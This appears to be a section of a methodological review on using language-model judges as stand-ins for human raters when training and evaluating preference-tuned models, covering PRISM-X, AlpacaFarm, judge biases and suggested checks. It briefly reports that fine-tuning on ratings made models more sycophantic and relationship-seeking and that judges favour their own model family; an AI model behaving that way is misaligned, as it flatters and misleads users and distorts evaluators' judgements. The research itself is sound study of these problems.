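The largest recent test covers conversations instead of single answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

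- Llama 3.1 8B in its standard form
- a Llama model prompted with information about the participant
- Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO on everyone's earlier ratings
- the same model trained with a version of DPO that also learns a representation of each individual

GPT-4o then repeated the experiment, playing each participant from a profile of that person.

The simulated participants recovered the overall ranking of the models, and people clearly preferred the two fine-tuned models to the other two. The simulation did much worse on individual judgements, agreeing with people far less often than people agreed with their own choices. Self-agreement is a more informative benchmark than agreement between different people, because a simulation of one person should be able to match that person's consistent preferences.

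GPT-4o also amplified the effect of a model's position on the screen, raised different topics, and produced a much less varied set of users. Using it to simulate participants therefore changed the distribution of prompts as well as the preference classifier. An oracle that judges answers to a fixed set of human prompts avoids the change in prompts.

All the fine-tuned models in PRISM-X learned from human ratings, and the simulation replaced people only in the evaluation, so the study doesn't test whether labels from GPT-4o would have led to the same conclusion about training. It also ranks only four models. *AlpacaFarm* therefore remains the closer test of the experiments described here, despite its age.

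### Answers unlike the judge's training data

Training changes a model's answers, and researchers may not have checked the judge on the new ones. Raychev and colleagues, for example, had no human verdicts on the stories their models wrote late in training.

If this problem occurs, the judge and people should agree less often as training proceeds. An experimenter can test for it by collecting human verdicts on pairs from early and late checkpoints. With 200 verdicts at each stage and agreement of around 70%, the difference in agreement has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the test can detect a fall of about ten points but not a fall of three.

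Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found that transfer from synthetic to human text failed badly. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and divided the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They then asked language models to write an answer aimed at each level, and used a simple predictor to infer an answer's level from scores for its logic, emotion and expression.

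| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Picks the top answer of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.947 | 89.5% |
| Real answers | AI answers | 0.759 | 80.0% |
| AI answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25.4% |

Predictors trained on AI answers did no better than guessing on human answers. In answers meant to be more engaging, the language models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Popular human answers were more emotional and more memorably written, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

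These results need careful interpretation because the labels on the AI answers record what the models were aiming for, and no judge had compared the answers. In something closer to a test of an oracle, four language models judged the real answers directly and also did badly, with correlations between −0.127 and 0.182.

Votes are also a poor measure of considered preference. Zhang and colleagues treat them only as signs of engagement, and their human evaluation disagreed with the votes. When annotators compared AI answers with matched real ones, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs, although they judged it less human-like 93.3% of the time. An oracle that values explicit reasoning could therefore predict fairly well which answer people choose in a careful comparison, but predict upvotes badly. Raychev and colleagues trained their oracle on Reddit votes, so it may be closer to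 a model of engagement.

### Shared tastes and shared families

People and judges often favour the same superficial features. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulator 64%. For answers with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. Optimising for these preferences made answers longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 raised the average to 570.

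If people and the oracle both like long answers, a method that produces longer answers will do well with both, and the oracle's ranking will hold for people. The developers suspect that length explains why people preferred the small PPO model to ChatGPT, which was instructed to keep its answers short. In a later evaluation with a slightly different simulator, ChatGPT without that instruction won 89% of comparisons, against 44% for PPO. The original result accurately reflected what people chose, but it was a poor guide to which model was better.

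A human sample cannot detect this kind of flaw, because the people in it have the same taste. Comparing the methods only on pairs of similar length would reveal more. Kirk and colleagues found a similar problem with social behaviour. Fine-tuning on people's ratings made their models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rated these traits highly in a short conversation, but the researchers worry about the long-term effects.

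A bias that people don't share is easier to detect. *AlpacaFarm* found that simulated annotators favour answers from the model they are built on. The simulator scored both GPT-4 and ChatGPT about nine points higher than people did. But this favouritism can't explain every error, because the simulator scored Davinci001, another OpenAI model, eight points lower than people did.

In a more extreme case from research on search engines, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested language-model judges on search rankings that the researchers already knew how to order from best to worst. The judges reversed that order, placing every ranking produced with a language model above reference rankings that should have placed higher.

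When all the trained models come from one family, the judge's bias towards that family matters mainly if some methods change the model's style more than others. If they do, evaluating the same models with a judge from another family should change the gap between the methods.

### Labels that are too easy to learn

An oracle's labels may be easier to learn than people's, which would make any method that depends on a proxy look better than it would with human labellers. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, the proxies matched the oracle's labels on 80% to 85% of pairs, while the oracle had matched human labels on only 68.8%.

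Part of this difference is harmless, because disagreement among people limits any model's accuracy on their labels. But inconsistent labels also make the proxy less accurate, a problem that the oracle's labels largely remove. This can change an experiment's conclusions, as it did with the clean GPT-4 prompt, which hid over-optimisation and ranked PPO and best-of-n in the wrong order.

The gap is even wider in the engagement study. The predictor reached a correlation of 0.947 when trained and tested on AI answers, but only 0.359 when trained and tested on real ones.

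Adding noise can make the oracle's labels harder to predict. If Zhang and Ranganath flipped about a fifth of the labels, the accuracy of their proxies would fall to roughly 69% even if the proxies learned just as well as before. In practice the proxies would learn less well from noisy labels, so flipping fewer would be enough to reach 69%. Matching that accuracy doesn't guarantee that the noise is of the right kind.

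### Checks before making a claim about people

The easiest check is to have a second oracle evaluate the models already trained. It should differ from the first in its training data as well as its base model, since two judges fitted to the same labels are likely to share mistakes. A more demanding check is to repeat the labelling and training with the second oracle. If the ranking of methods changes, it depends on the choice of judge, and the experimenter has no grounds for claiming that it holds for people.

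If the two oracles agree, the result is harder to interpret, because judges from different companies can evidently share standards that people don't. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, used judges from three companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The judges agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did, but the best of them had a correlation of only 0.33 with the average human score.

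A second evaluation also has to be large enough. Raychev and colleagues ran 80 comparisons with a second judge, which were too few to answer their question. Distinguishing 55% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons.

The experimenter should also vary the noise and sharpening. A reasonable minimum is to repeat the main comparison with hard labels, with labels sampled from the judge's unsharpened probabilities, and with some labels flipped. If one method wins only when the labels are clean, its advantage may disappear with real annotators. If a few thousand human labels are available, they can help the experimenter choose among these versions. The experimenter trains the same proxy on the human labels and on each version of the oracle's labels, and prefers the version that gives held-out accuracy closest to that on the human labels.

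Researchers can test whether people like what the oracle-trained models produce by collecting human verdicts on the final models' answers. Showing people two methods' answers side by side is more efficient than comparing each with a third model. At the price *AlpacaFarm* paid for evaluation, about 30 cents a verdict, 400 comparisons would cost $120. The sample should include the prompts on which the oracle most strongly prefers one method, and a separate random set for estimating the win rate.

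Testing the methods themselves requires human labels for training as well as evaluation. PPO trained on human labels was the best method in the experiment, but PPO trained on simulated labels brought no improvement that people could see. An experimenter who had trained only on simulated labels would have rejected PPO. Retraining the two leading methods on human labels is expensive, but it is the only one of these checks that directly tests which method a developer with human data should use.

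The experimenter should state who supplied the labels in the oracle's training data, what they were asked, which models or people wrote the answers, and whether any of the same pairs appear in the experiment. Readers need these details to distinguish a result about Reddit votes from one about paid annotators' choices. Without human verdicts on the final models, a paper can report that DPO beats SFT under a judge fitted to Anthropic's labellers, but it shouldn't report that people prefer DPO.
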